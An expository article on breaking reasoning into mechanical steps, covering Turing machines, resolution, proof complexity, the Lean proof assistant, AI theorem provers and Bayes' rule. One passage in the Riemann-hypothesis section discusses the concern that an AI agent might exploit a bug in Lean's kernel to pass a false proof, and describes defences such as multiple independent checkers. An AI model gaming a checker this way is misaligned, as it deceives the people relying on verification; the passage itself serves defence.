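# Breaking reasoning into primitive steps that machines can execute

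## What counts as a primitive step

Breaking reasoning into primitive steps means rewriting it as a sequence of operations so simple that a machine, or a person who follows instructions without understanding them, can carry out each one. This reasoning includes deduction, where a conclusion follows from statements one already accepts, and the revision of beliefs in light of new evidence. Philosophers and mathematicians have worked on this idea since at least the seventeenth century. It underlies the theory of computation, automated theorem proving and part of current research in artificial intelligence (AI).

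Take someone who wonders, at two in the afternoon, whether to carry a parcel to the post office:

1. On public holidays the post office closes at noon.
2. Today is a public holiday.
3. So the post office closes at noon today. (From 1 and 2.)
4. It is two o'clock.
5. So the post office is closed. (From 3 and 4.)
6. A neighbour says she has just bought stamps at the counter.
7. So it is less likely than it seemed that the post office is closed. (From 5 and 6.)

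Line 3 comes from an *inference rule*, a pattern for deriving a new statement from statements already held. This rule allows "this is G" to be derived from "every F is G" and "this is an F". Applying it requires matching the forms of sentences, but no knowledge of post offices. Carrying out a step by a fixed rule like this, with no judgement left to the person or machine applying it, is called *mechanical execution*. Line 7 is a *belief update*, a change in the probability that the person gives to a claim in response to evidence, and there are rules for making such updates too.

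Line 5 looks as simple as line 3, but it assumes that two o'clock is later than noon and that an office that closes at noon stays closed for the rest of the day. The writer could add both assumptions as separate lines or leave line 5 as it stands. That choice is part of the *decomposition*, the division of a task into smaller tasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. A *primitive step* is an operation that a given decomposition does not break down further and that a machine or worker can carry out directly. So the same step may be primitive in one decomposition but not in another, depending on what the machine or worker can already do.

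The list doesn't show why these lines were chosen over others. The person also knew the price of a stamp and the neighbour's surname, and could have drawn conclusions from those. *Selection* means deciding which rule to apply and what to apply it to, while *execution* means applying the chosen rule. A machine might execute every step in the list while a human still did all the selecting.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, planned a notation with a sign for every concept and a calculus for operating on the signs. He hoped that two people who disagreed could then say "let us calculate" and find out who was right. He never completed the notation, and nobody in his time had an exact definition of calculation.

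### Turing's human calculator

Alan Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave such an account by looking at what a person does when working out a number with pencil and paper. (The German word names the problem of finding a general method that tells whether a formula of logic is provable. "Computer", in the paper, still means the person.)

Turing simplified the process of a person calculating on paper one part at a time. The paper is divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and a single row is enough because the second dimension is only a convenience. The number of symbols is finite, because among infinitely many symbols some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. The number of states of mind is finite for the same reason. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and their next action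 depends only on the symbols in view and their current state of mind.

Turing split the work of a person doing a computation into operations "so elementary that it is not easy to imagine them further divided". Each operation changes at most one symbol or shifts attention to a square within a fixed distance, and may also change the person's state of mind.

Turing's example of theorem numbers shows how strictly he used the word "elementary". A reader of a mathematical paper recognises "Theorem 12" at a glance. But to identify Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper, the reader would have to compare two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil. Recognising a number can therefore count as one step only if the number is short enough, and a longer one requires a series of steps.

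Turing offered a way to replace the "state of mind", which might seem to leave room for judgement, with a note made of symbols on paper. Suppose the person stops after every step, goes away and forgets everything. To resume, the person needs a note that explains how to carry out one step and how to write the next note.

The machine that Turing defined on this basis reads one square at a time. A table gives its whole behaviour. The one below, from his paper, makes a machine print 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each figure:

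| State | Symbol read | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | print 0, move right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | move right | q3 |
| q3 | blank | print 1, move right | q4 |
| q4 | blank | move right | q1 |

Turing contended that operations of this kind suffice for any calculation of a number. He could not prove this, since the claim links an informal notion to a formal one, and he admitted that arguments for it must ultimately appeal to intuition. The best evidence at the time was agreement between people who had started from different places. Turing outlined a proof that his definition matched one by the American logician Alonzo Church. Emil Post had independently described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and has five "primitive acts": mark the box, erase the mark, step right, step left, and check whether the box has a mark. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and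 Carnielli, 1989) reprints Post's 1936 paper beside Turing's. Post considered the general claim a working hypothesis that needed continual verification, and he objected to hiding it inside a definition. No one has since found a pencil-and-paper calculation that contradicts the claim.

Both men described a worker who already has the directions. Turing did, however, mention a second sort of device, the choice machine, which at certain points stops until an outside operator picks how it should go on. He remarked that machines for axiomatic systems would be like this, since at most points in a proof several moves are permissible. In a footnote he showed how to dispense with the operator. Let every choice be between 0 and 1. A proof that depends on the choices $i_1, i_2, \ldots, i_n$ then gets the number

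$$2^n + i_1 2^{n-1} + i_2 2^{n-2} + \cdots + i_n,$$

so that the choices 1, 0, 1 give proof number 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13. An automatic machine carries out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on, and in time reaches every proof there is. Selection can therefore be mechanical too, at least in principle. The price is that fifty two-way choices already make about $10^{15}$ sequences to go through.

### The trivial sense and the real one

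Turing's analysis makes one version of the question too easy, because any program that runs on a computer is already a sequence of primitive steps, even the programs people find hardest to understand.

A *neural network* is a program that multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers, called parameters, and adds up the products. It then passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and repeats these steps over many layers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the parameters by adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A *language model* is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a text and computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. It produces whole answers by adding one piece at a time.

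A person with enough paper and time could run a language model by hand. Each step would be a multiplication, an addition or another equally simple operation, and an inspector could check every one. But if the model were asked whether the post office is open on a holiday, a step such as "multiply 0.31 by −1.7 and add the result to the running total" would have no evident connection with the question. The inspector could confirm all the arithmetic without learning whether the post office was open or why the model answered as it did.

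Turing's analysis does not distinguish explicit systems from learned ones, because both consist of primitive steps in his sense. The important difference is whether each step also has a meaning that a person can check. In an *explicit system*, someone has written the steps in a readable form and stated what each one means. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from parameters that were adjusted by training, so its steps do not come with stated meanings.

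### Reasoning as exact rule application

In *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, a position paper for ICML, a major machine learning conference, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) try to define reasoning in a way that covers both kinds. They argue that AI researchers constantly report "reasoning" without defining it, and often take correct answers on a test as proof that it happened. They set out the details in an earlier version, *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025).

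At each time $t$ the reasoner is in a state

$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle,$$

where $B_t$ stands for its current beliefs, $E_t$ for the evidence it has received from outside, and $R_t$ for its current rules. New evidence may arrive, and then a rule $r$ from the current set produces the next beliefs:

$$B_{t+1} = r(B_t, E_{t+1}).$$

Another kind of rule, the meta rule, changes the rule set itself, so a system can revise how it reasons. In the post office example, lines 1 and 2 are starting beliefs, the clock and the neighbour provide evidence, and the "every F is G" pattern is one of the rules. Someone who learned that the neighbour likes practical jokes might use a meta rule to drop the rule "believe what the neighbour says".

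Lawrence and Maasch call a transition *valid* if and only if it results from applying a rule in the current set to the current state. The system must apply the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes", but the rule itself can still involve probabilities or approximations. *Soundness* also requires the premises to be true, so a flawless derivation from a wrong opening time is valid but unsound.

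In this scheme, a separate function takes the current rules, beliefs and evidence and selects one rule to apply. This function is part of the reasoner, not part of the definition of reasoning. Programmers may write it by hand, train it from data, or have it choose at random. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a process is still valid if its selector picks rules at random, works against the goal, or always returns the rule "change nothing". The person who spends the afternoon deducing facts about stamps is therefore reasoning validly, even though this will never answer the question about the parcel.

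Drawing the line there is useful because it lets a checker ignore where a step came from, as a proof kernel (the small program that checks every step of a formal proof) does. But it leaves out much of what people admire in good reasoning, and Lawrence and Maasch themselves assign "agency, intelligence, or creativity" to selection.

Validity alone is also very easy to achieve. As Lawrence and Maasch point out, a program that answers "4" to every question meets the standard. So does a simple next-word predictor that works from counts. If "post" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "office" comes next in 120 of those cases, the predictor gives "office" a probability of 120/200, or 0.6, and then picks the likeliest word. This predictor is a middle case, because a person can check what each of its numbers means, but the numbers measure only how often words appear next to each other, and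 a false sentence can be made of very common word pairs.

The breadth of the definition causes a harder problem. Rules may be learned, and almost any function can be a rule, so someone could declare an entire neural network to be a single rule that takes a question as evidence and returns an answer as a belief. Because the hardware applies that rule exactly, the system would count as reasoning validly in one step, but this would not explain how it reaches its answers. Lawrence and Maasch coin the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that produces reasoning-like output without a valid mechanism behind it. The label is meaningful only once someone has specified which rules the system is supposed to follow, such as those of logic or arithmetic. Lawrence and Maasch leave this to researchers, with a checklist that requires them to state the rules, beliefs and evidence for each problem.

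Not everyone agrees that reasoning is a matter of following rules. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, argues that a person's reasoning has to reflect her own take on her evidence, and that following a rule does not capture this. He may well be right about people, but mechanical execution deliberately leaves out anyone's take on the evidence, and Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about natural minds. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that some reasoning consists purely in imitating the principles of reasoning without grasping them, and that language models do this usefully if unreliably. That dispute is partly about what the word "reasoning" should cover. Imitation also poses a practical problem for anyone who wants checkable steps, because an imitated step may be correct without there being any rule to check it against.

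### Carroll's tortoise

The definition keeps rules separate from beliefs. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows why writing the rules down as further beliefs fails.

The Tortoise accepts two statements drawn from Euclid, (A) that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to some third thing. It does not accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force it to by logic. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, since a reader might accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them. Achilles then adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, and the process continues. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one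 steps and has several million left.

Each new line gives the Tortoise another statement to believe but no new ability. It never writes down Z on the basis of A and B. In the notation of Lawrence and Maasch, Achilles keeps adding to $B$ when the Tortoise lacks something in $R$.

Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, survey a debate that grew out of this. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a cooperative person who cannot pass from a universal statement to its instances. The person believes that all ravens are black, hears that there is a raven in a closed box, and cannot say what colour it is. A friend tells the person that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The person believes this too but still cannot say what colour the raven is, because applying the principle to the statement about ravens is itself a move from a universal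 statement to an instance. Line 3 of the post office example needs the same move.

Kripke concluded that nobody can adopt such a basic rule merely by accepting it. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, reply that a person can adopt one by training, as a high jumper starts from written instructions and practises until the movements are automatic. Even on their account, a person can't reason with a stated rule until practice has turned it into a skill.

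A mechanical calculator adds according to rules that are built into its parts and written nowhere inside it. A general-purpose computer follows a written program, but only because its hardware has other rules built in that make the written ones take effect. Any rule that is written down in one device could be built into another, so designers have wide freedom over which rules to write down, but they must build in some. Turing's paper already contains the extreme case. His universal machine reads the description of any other machine from its tape and then computes whatever that machine would compute. The other machine's entire table is data on the tape, but the universal machine's own table has to be built in, because nothing would happen if it were only more symbols on the tape.

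### Why anyone wants explicit steps

One reason is that readers can inspect the steps. Lawrence and Maasch treat the rules as the explanation of a conclusion, since each rule justifies the line it produced. A reader who doubts that the post office is closed can go to line 5 and find the unstated assumption that it does not reopen in the afternoon. This works only if the steps shown produced the answer. A language model can also write out tidy reasoning before it answers, but researchers have had to devise tests of whether that text reflects what the model computed.

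Written rules are also fairly easy to correct, as Devitt and Roberts observe, because one can edit the program. Changing rules built into hardware takes engineering, and human skills are hard to change for a similar reason. If the post office starts staying open until three on holidays, someone can rewrite line 1 and work through the later lines again, but a trained network has no such line to edit.

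Some AI researchers think the process behind a system's answers matters less than its performance, as long as it keeps scoring well. Lawrence and Maasch answer "sometimes yes, sometimes no", which seems fair. Tests cover a finite number of cases, and good scores are least useful when conditions differ from the test, rare events matter, someone is trying to make the system fail, or a mistake would have serious consequences.

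People also hope that explicit steps will limit what a system can do, and some proposals for AI safety depend on this. Explicit rules do limit what a machine can do at each step. A machine with the four-line table above cannot print a 2, because no line permits it. But a person may understand every line of a table and still be unable to tell what the machine will eventually do. Turing proved that no general process can determine from an arbitrary machine's table whether the machine will ever print a 0. The answer is easy for many particular tables, including the one above, which prints a 0 on its first move.

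## Carrying out deductions by rule

Line 3 of the post office example came from an inference rule. A machine can apply such a rule only if someone has spelled out how to compare two sentences and what to write down when they match. Logicians have done this with operations on symbols, and the operations are few enough to describe in full.

### Modus ponens and matching

*Modus ponens* is the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q. To apply it to a list of sentences, a program looks for a sentence of the form "if … then …" and checks whether the part between "if" and "then" matches another sentence in the list, symbol for symbol. If so, it copies the part after "then" to the end of the list.

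A program could just as easily apply a bad rule, such as one that goes from Q and "if P then Q" to P. Suppose the office always closes at noon on public holidays, and it closed at noon today. By this rule, today is a public holiday, though it may only be a Saturday. Logicians call a set of rules *sound* if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. (Lawrence and Maasch used the word for a single argument and required its premises to be true as well.) A set of rules is *complete* if it can derive everything that follows from the premises, meaning every statement that is true in all possible situations where the premises are all true.

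Modus ponens is sound but not complete. It cannot derive "the office is open" from "the office is open or the neighbour is joking" and "the neighbour is not joking", because neither premise contains an "if". With sound rules of this kind, whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added, so the neighbour's remark in line 6 could not weaken line 5 by deduction alone.

Comparing sentences symbol for symbol is too strict for general statements. "If day x is a public holiday, the office closes at noon on day x" contains the variable x, which stands for any day, while the fact to match it with mentions today. *Unification* is a procedure that looks for replacements for the variables that make two expressions identical:

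1. Read both expressions from left to right and stop at the first place where they differ. If there is no such place, they match.
2. If neither has a variable at that place, they cannot match.
3. If one has a variable there and the other has a longer expression containing the same variable, they cannot match either.
4. Otherwise, replace the variable with the other expression everywhere in both, and start again.

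To match *Before(x, next(x))*, which states that every day comes before the next one, with *Before(today, y)*, the program starts at the first difference, between x and "today". It replaces x with "today" and gets *Before(today, next(today))*. The next difference is between *next(today)* and y, and replacing y with *next(today)* makes the two expressions identical. If the second expression had been *Before(y, y)*, the program would have had to match y with *next(y)*. Step 3 stops that attempt because no replacement works, since y would have to be the day after itself. Unification also never makes a variable more specific than the match requires. For example, it matches *Holiday(x)* with *Holiday(y)* by replacing x with y, without choosing a particular day.

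### Resolution

In 1965 J. Alan Robinson published *resolution*, a single rule, designed for machines, that builds unification into each inference. *The Birth of Prolog* (Bembenek, 2016) summarises the argument that earlier theorem-proving programs ran into avoidable combinatorial problems because they relied on simple rules that logicians had made for people. Such a program might put "today" for x, then "tomorrow", then the day after, and test each resulting set of sentences. Unification computes the useful replacement directly.

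Resolution works on *clauses*. A clause is a list of simple statements, or denials of simple statements, with "or" between them. "If P then Q" becomes "not P, or Q", and a claim that something exists becomes a claim about a newly named thing. In the usual notation ∨ stands for "or" and ¬ for "not", and the rule is

$$\frac{A \lor P \qquad B \lor \neg P}{A \lor B}$$

where A and B are whatever else the two clauses contain. The rule is sound because P is either true or false. If P is true, the second clause can hold only through B, and if P is false, the first can hold only through A. When the two occurrences of P contain variables, the program first unifies them and makes the same replacements in A and B. MathWorld describes one further operation, *factoring*, which unifies literals within a single clause and drops the duplicates. Modus ponens is the special case in which A is empty.

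To prove a conclusion by resolution, a program adds the denial of that conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. The table shows these steps for the post office example. Its second line is the assumption that was unstated in the original example.

| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Holiday(x) ∨ Noon(x) | Premise: on holidays the office closes at noon |
| 2 | ¬Noon(y) ∨ Shut(y) | Premise: if it closes at noon, it is shut at two |
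| 3 | Holiday(today) | Premise |
| 4 | ¬Shut(today) | Denial of the conclusion |
| 5 | ¬Noon(today) | From 2 and 4, with "today" for y |
| 6 | ¬Holiday(today) | From 1 and 5, with "today" for x |
| 7 | the empty clause | From 3 and 6 |

A clause is true when at least one of its parts is true, so the empty clause can never be true. The four starting lines therefore cannot all be true, and if the three premises are true, line 4 must be false.

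Resolution has to start by denying the conclusion because it cannot always derive the conclusion directly. For example, it cannot go from P to "P or Q", even though "P or Q" follows from P. But Robinson proved that whenever a set of clauses contradicts itself, some series of resolution steps reaches the empty clause. In that sense, one rule is enough for all of *first-order logic*, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" in which people can state most of mathematics.

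### Three pigeons in two holes

Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but not that it is short. A well-known puzzle shows how bad this can get. Three pigeons, A, B and C, have to sit in two holes, and no two may share. Write a1 for "pigeon A sits in hole 1", and so on. Nine clauses state the puzzle:

- Every pigeon has a hole: a1 ∨ a2, b1 ∨ b2, c1 ∨ c2.
- No two share hole 1: ¬a1 ∨ ¬b1, ¬a1 ∨ ¬c1, ¬b1 ∨ ¬c1.
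- No two share hole 2: ¬a2 ∨ ¬b2, ¬a2 ∨ ¬c2, ¬b2 ∨ ¬c2.

Eleven resolution steps derive the empty clause from these clauses. The first four amount to supposing that B is in hole 1. Then A must be in hole 2, so C must be in hole 1 with B, which is a contradiction. This gives ¬b1. The fifth step puts B in hole 2, and the remaining six force both A and C into hole 1, which is again a contradiction.

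Worrell's lecture notes give the general version, with n pigeons and n − 1 holes. The formula has n clauses of the first kind and one for every pair of pigeons in every hole, which makes a manageable 415 clauses for ten pigeons. The proofs grow much faster. Haken (1985) showed in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial in the length of the formula bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof. The growth is exponential in the number of pigeons, since for some constant δ > 0 and all large n, every proof needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps. The length of the formula grows roughly as the cube of n, which probably explains why Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound superpolynomial and credit later authors with exponential ones.

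Even a program that always picked the best possible next step would need an enormous number of steps, because Haken's theorem applies to the shortest possible proof. Different rules can allow shorter proofs, however. Haken notes that *extended resolution*, which lets the prover introduce a new letter as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones, has proofs of polynomial length for the same formulas.

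For the pigeons, a good abbreviation describes a reshuffle. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If some other pigeon was sitting in the last hole, move it to the place that the removed pigeon has left. Let $p_{ij}$ mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. The new letter, for each remaining pigeon i and hole j, is

$$q_{ij} \;\leftrightarrow\; p_{ij} \lor (p_{i,n-1} \land p_{nj}),$$

with ∧ for "and". If n pigeons fitted into n − 1 holes, the q's would describe n − 1 pigeons fitting into n − 2 holes. Repeating the move ends with two pigeons in one hole. The proof is now short, but there are endlessly many abbreviations that a program could introduce, and the rules contain no hint that this is the one to try.

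Haken's theorem also does not limit how quickly a program could settle such questions by other methods. Many researchers had long accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that any method for deciding whether a set of three-part clauses can all be true takes time exponential in the number of letters. OpenAI's models disproved it in October 2026, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The disproof does not answer the P versus NP question, which asks whether some method takes only polynomial time, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

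### What no program can decide

The pigeon puzzle uses six letters, and each can appear in a clause plain, negated or not at all, so there are at most $3^6 = 729$ different clauses. A program that keeps resolving will therefore eventually reach the empty clause or run out of new ones.

With variables, the number of conclusions a program can derive can be unlimited. Suppose a program is given *Holiday(today)* and the premise that the day after a holiday is always a holiday, and someone asks it whether there is a strike today. It can derive *Holiday(next(today))*, then *Holiday(next(next(today)))*, and so on forever. A person can see that none of these conclusions will bear on strikes, but no general method exists for recognizing this kind of irrelevance.

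Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable, and Church reached the same result independently. Turing showed how to write, for any machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A program that could tell whether any given formula is provable could therefore tell whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which Turing had already shown to be impossible.

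The theorem rules out a program that accepts every first-order formula and always stops with a correct "provable" or "not provable". A program can still find a proof whenever there is one by trying all resolution steps in a fair order. But it cannot always answer "not provable", because even after a million fruitless steps it may still find a proof. Nobody can compute in advance how long to wait, since the program could then run for that long and safely answer "not provable". The theorem does not apply to some restricted parts of logic, such as puzzles without variables, or to checking a finished proof, which only requires going through the lines that are there.

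In his incompleteness theorem of 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms that a machine could write out can settle every question of ordinary arithmetic. Even if the rules derive everything that follows from the axioms, some truths of arithmetic don't follow from them.

### The Logic Theorist

Despite these theorems, programs can still find many proofs of moderate length if they have some way to choose steps. In 1956, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the first well-known program of this kind, the Logic Theorist. It tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It started with five axioms, modus ponens and a rule for substituting expressions for variables. It usually worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, using rules of thumb to pick promising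 axioms and earlier theorems instead of trying every possibility.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, according to both *The Logic Theorist and its children* and Popular Science. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the proof in a short article that listed the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it.

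The score is limited evidence of how difficult the theorems were, because all 52 belong to the part of logic without "every" and "some", where a program can settle any question by a fixed routine. A few years later the logician Hao Wang wrote a program around such a routine, and it proved more than two hundred theorems from that part of the book in minutes. Newell, Shaw and Simon used rules of thumb because they were interested in how people find proofs. Mathematicians mostly care about questions for which no fixed routine is available.

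### Lean and its kernel

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or other programs write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, now the best-known proof assistant. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that later researchers can reuse the definitions and lemmas others have added to it.

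In Lean, a proof is an expression, and a statement is that expression's type, much as "whole number" is the type of the expression 2 + 3. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The post office argument fits on a few lines:

```
theorem shut (h : ∀ d, Holiday d → Shut d)
    (t : Holiday today) : Shut today :=
  h today t
```

Here `h` is a proof that on every day d, if d is a holiday, the office is shut. Applying `h` to `today` gives a proof that if today is a holiday, the office is shut today. Applying this result to `t`, the proof that today is a holiday, is modus ponens. To check the theorem, Lean works out the type of `h today t` and compares it with the declared type, `Shut today`. If they differ, Lean rejects the proof.

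People seldom write long proofs in this form. They write *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction", which large, complicated programs turn into full expressions. Errors in those programs do little harm, because every proof in Lean has to pass through the kernel, a small trusted component described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). A faulty tactic may produce an expression that the kernel rejects, leaving the author without a proof, but the tactic alone cannot make a false theorem pass. To trust a result with a million lines of proof, a reader has to trust the kernel and read the statement and the definitions it uses.

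### Learned systems that find the proofs

A kernel's check doesn't depend on how a proof was found, so a program can search for one by guessing. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, works this way. Its neural network receives the current state of an unfinished proof, meaning the available assumptions and what remains to be shown, and suggests tactics. Lean runs the tactics and returns the new states. The network estimates how promising each state is, and a search program selects which to explore further. To train AlphaProof, the researchers used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into a much larger number of Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and training on each success made similar tactics more likely in later attempts.

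At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the one the fewest contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total.

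Progress since then has been very fast. A timeline on the Lean project's website records that in May 2026 Google DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, together with proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In early September Anthropic formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, turning it into Lean code. A swarm of AI agents took 11 days and wrote some 13 million lines, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the Fermat result "hardly caused a stir" and that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow.

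Formalising known proofs has revealed mistakes in them. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that in the process the company found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

The same methods work on open problems. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is about waves, which can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is far milder than in the worst case. It had been settled only in two dimensions, and the new proof covers all dimensions. The local smoothing conjecture implies two other famous conjectures in analysis, Kakeya's and Stein's. The proof uses a newly constructed auxiliary equation, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*,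 and the Lean version was ready the next day.

AlphaProof searched inside Lean, one tactic at a time, whereas here OpenAI had an ordinary written proof first and a formal one a day later. A result with only a written proof is less well established. Quanta Magazine estimated that about a third of the results OpenAI released on 6 October came with formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

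None of this changed how a machine carries out a deductive step. When a proof of 13 million lines applies a general statement to a particular case, the kernel performs the same operation as in `h today t`, and a person could check that step by hand. Execution is therefore fully explicit, but nobody wrote the rules these newer systems use to choose steps. In AlphaProof a trained network ranked the tactics, and in the later systems language models chose the whole approach, including which auxiliary equation to construct. The Logic Theorist's rules of thumb were much cruder, but its programmers could point to the one used to select a given step.

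### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The division between the two is most extreme in a proof that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it holds, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The model did not do all of the selection itself either, since Alpöge had guided it for months.

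Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any such proof. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all of them.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so people have to judge that themselves. In this case, Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it.

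Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026) counted 175,187 modules without an error and records the checks in detail in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A redefined term or an extra axiom could go unnoticed in 17 million lines, and the proof might then not establish the original statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's original and found them identical, and Sutherland confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

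During the year, some people grew more worried that an AI agent might look for a bug in Lean's kernel to exploit, because that was easier than finding a proof. AI models had become good at finding bugs, Breitner writes, and for a short time people found a number of them in the kernel and in other checkers. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), mentions one in the official kernel that the developers fixed within four hours. Breitner had seen no agent attempt such an exploit unless someone had asked it to. Still, a selector that nobody can inspect is safe to use only if the checker has no bugs it could exploit.

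One defence is to have many checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Lean has 36. One of them, nanoda, accepted the complete Riemann proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. The other defence is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner had just finished one, con-leche, and it accepted the Riemann proof too.

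Even a flawless check covers only the theorem submitted to it. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by producing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The Lean proof establishes that one such space exists. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out, the six manuscripts released with it also argue that there are infinitely many. A reader still has to follow the written argument to check that claim.

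The proof that the con-leche checker cannot accept a false proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it relies on the program that checked it. Someone could write a further proof about that program, much as Achilles asked the Tortoise to accept one more premise each time. The series has to end with rules that people accept and a machine that simply applies them.

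## Updating beliefs by rule

By line 5 of the post office example, the person has deduced that the office is closed. Then a neighbour says she has just bought stamps at the counter. If she is telling the truth, the office is open, so the person now has statements that cannot all be true. A few resolution steps would prove that, but they would not show which statement to drop. The holiday hours may have changed, today may not be a holiday, the clock may be fast, or the neighbour may be joking, and accepting any one of these would remove the contradiction.

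The American philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argued from cases like this that reasoning "is not argument or proof" but a procedure for changing one's view, which involves "subtracting as well as adding" beliefs. He developed the idea in *Change in View* (1986). On his account, implication is a relation between statements, while inference is something a person does. Modus ponens guarantees that if P and "if P then Q" are true, Q is true. But someone who believes P and "if P then Q", and then finds strong evidence against Q, may do better to stop believing P.

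Other philosophers have tried to connect logic to belief more tightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* discusses their "bridge principles", which turn facts about implication into requirements on what people believe. One such principle forbids believing P and "if P then Q" while rejecting Q. It allows every other combination, so the person at the post office still has to choose among them.

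If beliefs come in degrees, a rule can make the choice by lowering some more than others. Degrees of belief also show a weakness in long deductions. Suppose an argument needs a hundred independent premises, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all are true is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, even if every step is sound.

### Bayes' rule

Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for its probability given some evidence E. There are two ways to calculate the probability that H and E are both true, and they have to agree:

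$$P(H \mid E)\,P(E) = P(E \mid H)\,P(H).$$

The same equation holds with "not H", written ¬H, in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

This is the odds form of *Bayes' rule*, named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. The odds of H after seeing the evidence (the *posterior* odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the *prior* odds) times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

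The equation only relates probabilities that someone holds at one time. Updating a belief requires an additional instruction to replace P(H) with the old P(H | E) after learning E and nothing else.

If 1% of people have a disease, the prior odds of having it are 1 to 99. A test that detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18, for a positive result. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 18 to 99 after one positive result, which is a probability of 18/117, or about 15%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive, while 495 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive, so only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct.

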